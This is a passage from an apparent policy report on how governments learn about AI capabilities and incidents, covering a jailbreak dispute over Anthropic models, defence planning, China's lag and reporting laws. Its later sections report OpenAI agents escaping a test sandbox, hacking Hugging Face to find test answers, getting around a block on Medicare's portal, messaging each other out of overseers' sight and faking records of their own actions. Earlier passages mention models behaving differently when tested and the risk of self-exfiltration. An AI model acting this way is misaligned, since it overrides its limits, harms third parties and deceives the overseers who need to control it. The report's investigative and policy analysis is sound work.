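The administration saw it differently. Lawfare quotes Sacks, who was no longer the White House's AI adviser, as saying the jailbreak enabled "operability of a cyber weapon". He was concerned that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, so if someone could remove the safeguards completely, the public version would be as dangerous as the restricted one.

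The dispute was therefore about whether Amazon's method unlocked everything Mythos could do or only a little routine security work. The retests support the second answer, and a jailbreak that gives people only what a much weaker model already offers adds little danger. CAISI, the government's testing unit, later examined the safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", but that account also comes from Anthropic.

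### "Not uniquely good"

By 16 June, nearly 150 security specialists had signed the letter. They called the Mythos models "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws and asked the government to lift the order (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). They mainly worried that defenders would lose a useful tool while America's adversaries kept improving theirs. In future, they wanted public rule-making and enough time for companies to fix a problem before the government acted (Defense One, 2026).

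The phrase is more accurate about Fable 5 than about Mythos. The letter's organiser, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn demonstrations like Amazon's into fully autonomous attacks. UK AISI's tests in April also showed that Mythos had a clear lead in long attacks. GPT-5.5 had narrowed that lead by May, but the newer version of Mythos still did better.

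Even so, a real lead did not justify the order. Only vetted partners had Mythos 5, and they were using it for defence, so switching it off deprived them of a tool without removing it from any known attacker.

In April, Stamos told Platformer, in *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, that limiting Mythos to defenders was "really necessary", and estimated that open-weight models would catch up in about six months. Clark thought Chinese open-weight models would need a year to a year and a half. Defenders therefore had until October 2026 by Stamos's estimate, and until some time between April and October 2027 by Clark's. Either way, they lost part of their head start when they went nearly three weeks without the model.

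### The government's case

Officials had good reasons to act quickly. Amazon was a large investor in Anthropic, so it had little to gain from a false alarm. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks says the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the administration "reluctantly" imposed the controls.

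An official in this position does not need to be sure that the danger is real. If a shutdown costs C and a serious attack would cost L, a shutdown is worthwhile when the chance *p* that it prevents the attack satisfies

p > C / L.

If the attack would do 100 times as much harm as the shutdown, a 1% chance of an attack is enough to justify the shutdown. An official facing an unexplained jailbreak on a Thursday night could reasonably have put the chance that high.

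But the same reasoning favours a short shutdown. The losses from it grow every day, and the probability should fall once testers find that weaker models can do the same things. Anyone with access to those models could have checked the main claim within days.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. On 26 June Lutnick let a named group of organisations use Mythos 5 again (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, counts 18 days offline.

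Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told The Irish Times that it is widely agreed nobody can fully fix jailbreaks in these models (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026). If a single narrow jailbreak were reason enough to withdraw a model, no company could keep one on sale.

One official gave Axios a better argument: any model as capable as Mythos should go through the administration first, so that the government can make sure its own systems are well enough protected. This argument does not depend on Amazon's finding. Anthropic had given notice before 9 June, and the same argument would have justified asking for a delay then, when it would have disrupted far fewer people.

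### What a prepared plan would have changed

A plan written in February could have listed the agencies that would get early access to a model with strong hacking abilities. CISA could then have started in April with whatever staff it had. The plan could also have included guidance on whether agencies could use a model from a company in a dispute with the Pentagon. That guidance would have required almost no resources, and agencies were still waiting for it in June.

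In June, an agreed way to judge a jailbreak would have helped most. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria: how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could discover it. Amazon's method would score low on the first, because weaker models could do the same. It might score high on the last, because it used ordinary requests. The overall result would therefore depend on how the criteria are weighted, and so far the companies drafting the proposal are the ones whose models would be judged under it.

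The plan would also have needed a better legal tool. A rule about foreign nationals could not separate attackers from defenders, and Anthropic could not apply it without shutting everyone out. Just Security argues that without broader safety rules, Commerce may be limited to private, one-off orders. If officials had been able to pause a model for a few days, giving reasons the company could answer, they would have had time to check Amazon's report. Anthropic might also have found such an order harder to refuse.

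No plan would have settled the disputes over autonomous weapons and whether reviews slow innovation. Earlier access also would not have quickly protected the utilities that officials worried about most. Security strategist Chris Grove told Axios that repairing the technology that runs a cargo ship or a cell tower is harder than updating software.

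## What does late or wrong knowledge do to national security plans?

Late knowledge of AI does the most harm to plans against threats that spread quickly, especially cyberattacks. It matters less for ships and aircraft, which take years to build regardless of what officials know about the latest model. Wrong knowledge can damage any plan, because a government may misjudge a rival, buy tools that fail, or leave valuable models poorly guarded.

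### How the United States makes a defence plan

A US defence plan goes through four stages: threat assessment, strategy, budget and *fielding*, which is the delivery of working equipment to the forces.

| Stage | Main product | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment | Annual threat assessment | Every year |
| Strategy | National Defense Strategy | Every four years; the latest took about a year |
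| Budget | Yearly request and a five-year funding plan | Starts more than two years before the year of spending |
| Fielding | Equipment in use | Over 12 years on average for major programmes; a faster route aims for five |

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence released its 2026 threat assessment on 18 March, according to The Cipher Brief, an online publication on national security. The existence of Claude Mythos Preview leaked eight days later. The next public assessment is not due until 2027, though intelligence agencies also write classified ones during the year.

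The National Defense Strategy turns the president's priorities into guidance for the armed forces. *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that the Biden administration took a year and a half to produce its version because Russia's invasion of Ukraine forced a rewrite. The Trump administration published the current strategy on 23 January 2026, eleven weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos.

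The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes the defense budget calendar. Pentagon leaders first set priorities, and then each service proposes a five-year funding plan. Officials turn the first year of that plan into a detailed request, which usually reaches the White House budget office in December and Congress in February. The money becomes available in October at the earliest.

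The strategy is supposed to guide the budget, but the 2026 strategy came out only about two weeks before the fiscal year 2027 budget request was due. By that point, work on a budget has normally been under way for more than a year. Drafts of the strategy had circulated since September, so budget officials may have seen its main ideas earlier.

Fielding new weapons takes longest. In its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed 104 of the Pentagon's costliest weapon programmes. It found that major programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and it expects that time to rise. The Pentagon's faster route should take five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology.

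The Pentagon does not always have to wait for the next budget, because it can move money between existing programmes within limits set by Congress or ask for supplemental funding. Defenders of the budget process make this point in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE)*. This flexibility helps with software licences or emergency repairs, which are small purchases by military standards, but it does not speed up the delivery of a submarine.

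### What two years of progress amount to

Over the 24 months between the start of a budget cycle and the first spending, the time horizon grows about 11-fold if it doubles every seven months and 64-fold if it doubles every four. A planner who assumed seven months when the true figure was four would underestimate the time horizon by a factor of about six by the time spending began.

Planning for the fiscal year 2027 budget, for example, would normally have started before October 2024, since the fiscal year began on 1 October 2026. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a time horizon of about 40 minutes. By February 2026, when the budget request was due in Congress, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, 18 times as long. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but even its lower limit of five hours is more than seven times o1's figure.

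The growth formula is no use for planning over the life of a weapons programme. Over five years it gives growth of about 380 times at the slower rate and 33,000 times at the faster one, and a planner cannot size a fleet from a range that wide. Over twelve years the slower rate alone gives growth of more than a million times, and nobody knows whether the trend will last that long.

The time horizon measures performance on software tasks, so neither 11 nor 64 is a measure of military power. An army also needs fuel, ammunition and trained people, and a model that can program for a week does not produce more of them. METR's tests have no enemy trying to deceive the model or cut its connection. The Cipher Brief points out that most military AI works only while connected to the internet, and that an enemy would quickly cut the connection.

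The factors can also understate a change. In UK AISI's simulated attack, Mythos completed under 40% more steps than Opus 4.6 on average, but only Mythos ever took over the whole network. For a company with weak defences, that difference matters far more than the increase in average steps.

### Less time to repair software

Once a model can find software flaws, defenders have to repair them before attackers get a similar model. In summer 2026, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, estimated on a Stanford podcast that American models were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones (Freeman Spogli Institute, *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*). By that estimate, a Chinese equivalent of Mythos would appear between October 2026 and January 2027.

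CISA waited up to three months for access to Mythos and so lost between a third and a half of the time available. An agency that had not heard of the model would have lost that time and probably more.

CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urges every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months. It also warns that after flaws are found, someone still has to decide which ones matter, write the repairs and install them. The evidence that AI tools for this work are effective comes mostly from pilots.

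If a utility's new AI scanner finds 100 flaws a week and its engineers can repair 60, about 1,000 known flaws will still be open after six months. Using AI to write the repairs would help, but CSIS cites experts who warn that AI-written code introduces new vulnerabilities in over 10% of its work. If that rate applied to repairs, closing 1,000 flaws would take about 1,100 repairs. A manager who plans for the scanner but not the engineers will learn about many more flaws without making the utility much safer.

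Wrong information can also enter a plan through expert advice. The same CSIS report says Mythos was reportedly able to breach the government's most sensitive classified systems in hours. The public evidence shows only that it quickly found flaws in such systems. The recommendation to repair software quickly is sound either way, but the breach claim might lead a reader to conclude that classified networks need money more urgently than water utilities do.

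### Unreleased models with too little protection

Anyone who steals a model's *weights*, its trained parameters, can run the model without paying the developer or following the developer's rules. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, proposed five levels of security for weights, each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop.

| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
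| 1 | An amateur |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate, or an employee working against the company |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers in an ordinary operation |
| 5 | The most capable states' hackers in a top-priority operation |

The last two levels differ mainly in how badly the attacking state wants the model. Officials who think a laboratory has only a slightly better version of its public chatbot may see level 4 as more protection than it needs. But if the model can actually attack whole networks or speed up AI research, a foreign government may make stealing it a top priority, and level 4 will not be enough.

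Christopher Covino and Oscar Delaney make a similar argument in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*. They say the real risk to the United States is the theft of unreleased models, although most attention goes to public ones. They think companies cannot protect these models without government help. Companies also have commercial reasons to spend too little on security. They will pay to protect their own profits, but a theft could harm many people who are not their customers.

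If the best Chinese models are six to nine months behind the best public American ones, and the best internal American models are three to six months ahead of those, China would gain nine to fifteen months by stealing one of the best internal models. With a four-month doubling time, the stolen model's time horizon would be about five to thirteen times as long as that of China's best model. This assumes that Chhabra's estimate is for public models and that China has no better secret model.

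The thief would still need enough computing power to run the model. As Chhabra said of distillation, "You can steal the recipe, but you still need a kitchen." The stolen copy would also become outdated as the developer kept training. But outsiders can hardly distil a model they cannot use, so the weights of an unreleased model are a more attractive target.

When leaked drafts revealed Mythos in March 2026, foreign intelligence services learned what Anthropic had before most of the US government did, although leaked drafts are far less dangerous than leaked weights. The model itself can also be a risk. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, warns that a model with strong hacking abilities might copy itself to outside computers, where its operators would have little control over it. Security against theft would not necessarily prevent that.

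### Tools that pass the test and fail in use

Armed forces have misjudged the reliability of software before. In 1991 a timing error stopped a Patriot missile battery from intercepting an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members. CNAS cites these cases to explain why the military spends so much on testing.

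Engineers can trace the rules in ordinary software, but an AI model learns its behaviour from data, so they have to use tests to predict what it will do. A model can do well in tests for the wrong reason. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. The agent seemed to have learned to get the coin, but when the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, it still ran to the right-hand end. A targeting or logistics system could have a similar fault that nobody notices until a war changes the conditions.

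Some models also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, showed signs of this suspicion over 80% of the time in some evaluations, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with the suspicion, the model behaved worse. A military buyer who relied on the ordinary test results would have overestimated how trustworthy it was.

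Even an honest test takes time. To be 95% confident that a tool fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 successes in a row, because

0.999^3000 ≈ 5%.

A new model is a new product, so the tester has to start again.

That is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's timetable. In a January 2026 strategy memo, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now also calls itself, set a target of deploying the latest models within 30 days of public release. Running three thousand trials in that time means 100 a day, which is easy if a computer can mark the results, as with sorting documents, but not if each trial is a field exercise. The memo lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers", and says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

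This judgement is reasonable for office work, where someone can correct a bad summary. It is much harder to defend for a system that chooses targets, yet the memo applies it to military AI in general. CNAS also sees the matter as urgent but argues that a lack of trust will soon limit what forces can do with AI more than the models' abilities will. Its suggestions include buying from at least two independent developers, so that forces can use one company's model to check another's.

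Military forces can also trust an AI tool too little. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, describes decision-makers torn between claims that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". A commander who remembers AI failing at simple arithmetic may turn down a tool that has worked well for a year.

### How far behind is China?

Estimates of China's lag differ partly because they measure different things.

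| Source | Lag | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Chhabra, Anthropic | 6–9 months | Best Chinese models against the American frontier |
| Sasha Baker, OpenAI | About 6 months | The same |
| Epoch AI | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 | Chinese models against American ones on a general index |
| Epoch AI | About 4 months | Open-weight models |
| UK AISI | 4–7 months | Cyber tasks |
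| DeepSeek, according to The Cipher Brief | 3–6 months | Open Chinese models against the best closed American ones |
| Assessments cited by CSIS | From none to just under a year | A Chinese model with cyber abilities like those of Mythos |

Officials should choose the estimate that fits the decision. For a hospital's software repairs, the lag on cyber tasks and how soon someone will publish the weights of a capable model from any country matter most. For export controls on chips, the lag across all abilities is more useful. An average of the seven estimates would not help with either decision.

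The same lag in months also means a larger gap in capability when models improve faster. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months, a model four months behind can do tasks half as long as the leader can, and one nine months behind can do tasks about a fifth as long. An adversary's models can become dangerous even if the lag stays constant because, as Chhabra points out, a model nine months behind the frontier can be dangerous if the frontier has moved far enough.

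All these figures depend on what outsiders can see. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China runs models it has not made public, so the true gap could be smaller or larger. American companies have unreleased models too. Comparing one country's secret model with the other's public one can make either country look far ahead.

The companies' estimates deserve some caution. Chhabra says the American lead would be about 18 months if Chinese developers did not distil American models. Outsiders cannot easily check that number, and it supports action against distillation, which would help Anthropic's business. Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, gives no such figure, but she agrees that distillation helps Chinese developers and thinks they would have very capable models without it. The two companies' estimates of the current lag are nonetheless close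 to Epoch AI's independent average, which makes them more credible.

The reaction to DeepSeek in January 2025 shows what can happen when people don't follow a rival closely. The Chinese company released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests. A week later, the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Many people mistakenly believed that DeepSeek had matched American laboratories for less than $6 million. That figure covered only the final training of the earlier model R1 was based on, and left out previous research and experiments.

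After DeepSeek's success, anyone who had assumed that China was several years behind had to change their mind, but some overcorrected and assumed it had caught up. Covino and Delaney still cited expert estimates of a seven-to-ten-month lag at the time. About a year and a half later, Anthropic estimated a lag of six to nine months. If both estimates are roughly right, China had not caught up in January 2025 and has not fallen much further behind since.

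The episode is also weak evidence that American chip controls failed, though some people drew that conclusion from it. According to The Cipher Brief, the House select committee on China found that DeepSeek had relied at least partly on restricted American chips. That suggests an enforcement problem, but does not show how well the company would have done without those chips. Chhabra thinks China might be in the lead if there had been no controls, though this too is a guess.

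### Do a few months matter to an army?

The Cipher Brief argues that the American lead is "effectively meaningless" from a military standpoint because armed forces take years to absorb AI and turn it into an advantage in battle. If so, learning about a new model a few months late should also matter little.

There is good evidence that absorption is slow, including GAO's 12-year average. Several of the national security leaders interviewed for *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), saw adoption as the decisive problem. The former navy secretary Richard Danzig compared a military that cannot assimilate AI to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that most military AI programmes get stuck between the prototype and trusted use, because they need clean data, secure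 computers and clear rules about who may decide what.

The Pentagon can move faster with office software. Its AI platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025, and within nine months more than 1.7 million of the Pentagon's roughly three million personnel had used it, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. But that figure includes people who tried the platform only once, and its new assistants are for unclassified work.

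Adding a product to that platform was slower. In June, Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported the planned date in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*, but the Pentagon missed it by nearly two months. ChatGPT arrived on 31 August under an agreement from 2025 (ExecutiveGov, *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*).

Changing AI suppliers has been fairly quick, though replacing one model with another is easier than changing how a brigade fights. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon was about to finish replacing Anthropic's models on its classified systems, roughly seven months after their dispute became public.

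Whether learning something a few months late matters depends on what share of the total delay those months make up. If an army needs five years to absorb a tool and learns about it six months late, it will be ready after five and a half years. Learning about it immediately would have shortened that by only 9%. If a hospital needs three months to repair its software and learns about a threat six months late, the repair will be done after nine months. Learning about the threat immediately would have shortened that by two thirds.

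The Cipher Brief's argument therefore applies best to ships, aircraft and command systems, especially against a rival that adopts technology just as slowly. It fails for cyberattacks, because a criminal group can start using a downloaded model within days. The theft of an unreleased model would also harm the United States long before anyone built it into a weapon. Biological weapons fall in between, because the attacker still has to learn laboratory skills that a model cannot supply.

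Armies also differ in how quickly they absorb technology. The Cipher Brief describes a Chinese system in which the armed forces can draw directly on civilian AI firms. Estes warns that a three-month lead in models could disappear if the other side puts its models to better use. Analysts who count only the months between American and Chinese models could misjudge the military balance even if their count is correct.

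For equipment that will last for decades, the long-term direction of AI matters more than the latest release. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. By 2040, that research would have reached a point otherwise expected around 2130. That is about fifty years after the planned end of life of the Navy's new Columbia-class nuclear submarines, some of which would still be awaiting their first deployment in 2040. The Navy could therefore have the wrong submarine even if it learned about every new AI model on the day of its release. The example is hypothetical, and Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no sound way to predict how much AI will speed up science.

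### What false alarms cost

A government that tries hard not to miss a threat will sometimes react to one that does not exist. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, for example, deprived defenders of a useful tool for 18 days over a jailbreak that added little danger.

A mistaken purchase can have lasting effects. Pruet and colleagues warn that a nation may invest too much in the wrong kind of AI and weaken itself against rivals that chose better. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that since 1990 the Pentagon's most expensive programmes have wasted billions while often failing to deliver anything usable, and gives the Army's augmented-reality headgear as an example. A ministry that overrates AI could easily repeat this by ordering systems before the technology is ready.

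The size of the response therefore matters as much as the accuracy of the warning. If an agency receives ten warnings a year and only one is correct, a $5 million check of its networks after each warning costs $50 million, which is worthwhile if it prevents one serious attack. Starting a $2 billion weapons programme after each warning would cost $20 billion, with $18 billion of it spent on threats that did not exist. Scenario methods can help planners prepare the cheaper responses in advance.

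A false alarm about a rival's progress could be the most damaging mistake. Pruet and colleagues compare two cases. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, a country that is behind has little reason to attack the leading country, because it can tolerate the gap. If a breakthrough could suddenly give the leading country a decisive advantage, the weaker country has a stronger incentive to strike first. That incentive depends on what the weaker country's government believes, so a mistaken report that a rival was close to such a breakthrough could start a war over an advantage that did not exist.

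## How do governments find out what happens inside AI companies?

Governments learn most of what they know about events inside AI companies from the companies themselves, sometimes weeks late. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers during internal tests, and no law clearly required the company to tell any government. Victims, employees and journalists provide some of the missing information, but each usually sees only part of what happened.

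### Two break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when they escaped from an isolated test environment. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the attack itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It had also told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the attack with its own tests four days after that announcement.

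The other break-in happened on 18 June, when an OpenAI agent was researching Australian public spending on medicine. The agent got around a block on some information in a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached non-public files. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had reached patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

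| 2026 | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Victim noticed | By 16 July | Not before OpenAI's notice |
| OpenAI connected it with its agents | 20 July | August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Government heard | Law enforcement by 16 July, from Hugging Face; White House adviser by 23 July | 10 September |
| Public heard | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 24 September |

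The White House adviser was Michael Kratsios. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) does not give the date of his briefing. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI also said it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, but gives no date for that contact.

Some of the delay in the Hugging Face case occurred inside OpenAI, whose technical report, published in August, describes earlier signals. On 26 May agents used a software flaw to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and going online without permission. Staff found the agents' message board after a security alert on 27 June but decided not to stop the test. OpenAI took the affected system offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later, but agents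 found another way out the next day.

In early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand why the message board mattered, so a government that knew everything they knew might still have missed the danger. The lag in understanding can begin inside a company, before any official is involved.

The Australian government learned of the Medicare break-in 84 days after it happened. OpenAI discovered it sometime in August, 44 to 74 days after the break-in, and took the remaining 10 to 40 days to tell the government. The company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. It then reported the break-in by email to a public mailbox for disclosures. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to both the delay and the email.

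The Australian government had also missed the break-in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official investigation would examine why. OpenAI found the break-in only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review its agents' past behaviour. Australia might still not know about the break-in if Hugging Face had not noticed that attack.

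### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI allowed three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to work at its offices for six days. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had successfully faked records of their own actions, though only on a small scale.

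This is good evidence about the agents, but a government can learn much less from it about the company. The review covered events from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May. According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how serious its security failures were or how well it responded. Most of the public evidence on those subjects comes from OpenAI's own 37-page report, which does include some embarrassing details, such as the June decision to let the test continue.

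METR now wants independent experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. It had already documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, escaping from tests or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The number of cases that companies have not disclosed is unknown.

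### What companies must report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal directly with models that companies use internally. The EU AI Act probably covers many of them too, though less clearly.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Internal use | Probably covered when a company puts a system into service for its own use | Covered, but some duties depend on undefined "extensive" use | Same as California |
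| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Regular information on internal models | General description of safety procedures | Confidential quarterly summary of catastrophic risks | Same as California |

Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But these deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", which both laws define narrowly. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a legal commentary by Arnold and Llerena (2026), explains that three of the four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In California a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths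 or $1 billion in damage.

A California official told a state hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research published their evidence of faked records, which strengthens the argument that the agents deceived OpenAI. The catastrophe condition is still hard to meet, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. Arnold and Llerena point out that the law requires a report only if a model was deceptive or dangerous, but officials may need the report to judge whether it was.

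The reach of the EU's incident-reporting rules is also uncertain and has yet to be tested. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* argues that the duty to report serious incidents begins only when a company places a model on the market. The model that did most of the hacking was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. But a company that builds a model into a system for its own use in the EU may count as having placed it on the market. The code of practice also calls for companies that sign it to report serious incidents throughout a model's life.

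The public may never hear of a report, even when it is compulsory. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-risk summaries from California's public records law (Counsel Stack). In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputed the accusation, and the state attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. In August, state assembly privacy committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying with the law.

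### How internal models escape the rules

The most detailed study of these gaps, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, January 2026), predates both break-ins. It examines the European and state laws and a federal bill, and finds that the rules mostly assume a company develops a product, tests it and then releases it. An internal model may never go through those stages. Staff can start using it as an experiment and gradually come to depend on it without anyone deciding to deploy it.

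SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" in-house. Neither law specifies whether "extensively" means many users, long use or access to important systems. A company could honestly describe a model as a research model while using it to write much of its code.

The company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to require a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January. Staff train it further every day in February, connect it to new tools and give it new work. By March it may be able to do much more than the January version, but the company has disclosed nothing because each change was small.

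The growth formula shows how large the total change could be. If the time horizon doubles every four months, its growth over a quarter and over an average week of that quarter is

2^(3/4) ≈ 1.68 and 1.68^(1/13) ≈ 1.04.

If the company discloses only updates that lengthen the tasks its model can do by at least 10%, it could make thirteen weekly updates of 4% without disclosing any of them, although together they would lengthen those tasks by about 67%. The regulator would eventually receive the quarterly summary, but the summary would not have to include the underlying test results. One remedy would be to compare each version with the last one the company disclosed. The third weekly update would then trigger a disclosure, because three 4% gains compound to about 12%.

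Regulators may also not know that an internal model exists. Users complain about public models, researchers test them and competitors scrutinize them, but purely internal models normally get none of this attention. New York will require large developers to register, so officials will know which companies to ask but will still not have a list of each company's models. The federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would let officials demand code and model weights, though they would first have to know whom to ask and what to ask for.

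The Hugging Face case partly supports this analysis, since the main attacker was an internal model and no reporting duty clearly applied. But Hugging Face noticed the attack, which shows that outsiders can detect internal models once they reach the internet. A model that speeds up research without leaving the company's network would be much harder to detect.

Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or lets it reach sensitive infrastructure. This would target the risk well, but officials would have to trust the company's description. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to check, but it could miss a dangerous model that uses little and catch a harmless one that uses a lot. They also compare AI with nuclear power, where American regulators keep inspectors on site and do not have to wait for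 an accident report.

### Whistleblowers, resignations and open letters

Employees can tell officials things that a company has no duty to report. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, with monthly updates on any investigation. In January, Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act.

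A whistleblower can identify a model, meeting or ignored warning, which gives investigators something specific to request. But the employee has to recognise that something is wrong and risk their career to report it. The team that saw agents reach the internet in May might have thought it was a routine fault. Some of its members might not have qualified for protection if their work did not include managing safety risks. IFP supports the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025 that would strengthen protection for people who report security vulnerabilities, broken laws or dangers to the public.

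A public resignation may provide few specifics. An Anthropic researcher quit in September 2026 over AI's dangers, and the company's lead safeguards researcher had left in February. Giving up a well-paid job is good evidence that a person is sincere, but it doesn't show whether they are right, and someone who wants to avoid legal trouble may say little about confidential work. Officials can learn more by asking former employees what they saw, if the law lets them answer.

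In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories thought their companies were close to fully automating AI research and that this would be seriously dangerous. With so many signatures, the concern is unlikely to be limited to a few discontented employees.

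But the letter gave little evidence that an official could check. IFP notes that the letter did not justify any of its main claims in detail, and that "pacing" could mean many different policies. Even "close" is ambiguous. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that full automation could come by 2028, while a simple METR forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of research tasks by 2032. A government with two years to prepare will need a very different plan from one with six. IFP found some evidence that automation is advancing quickly, but less evidence about how much it would speed up AI progress or how dangerous it would be.

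Employees can also talk to journalists, who may reveal unannounced incidents. In September Reuters connected OpenAI's agents with the hijacking of a German website in May, which had not previously been public. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the Hugging Face investigation, who said OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and someone had alerted the FBI. Such accounts can appear months before an official report, but readers usually cannot judge the sources or see the records behind them.

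### What Congress did

House members wrote to OpenAI to ask how the Hugging Face attack had happened. In the letter, published by Rep. Casar's office, they also called for hearings and a full investigation into the company's responsibility. Mission Local reports that Congress's demands for key records had achieved little by September. State attorneys general have been more forceful. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, and California's announced an investigation. Officials can use these powers to obtain records that a company would rather keep private, but only after they have heard of the incident.

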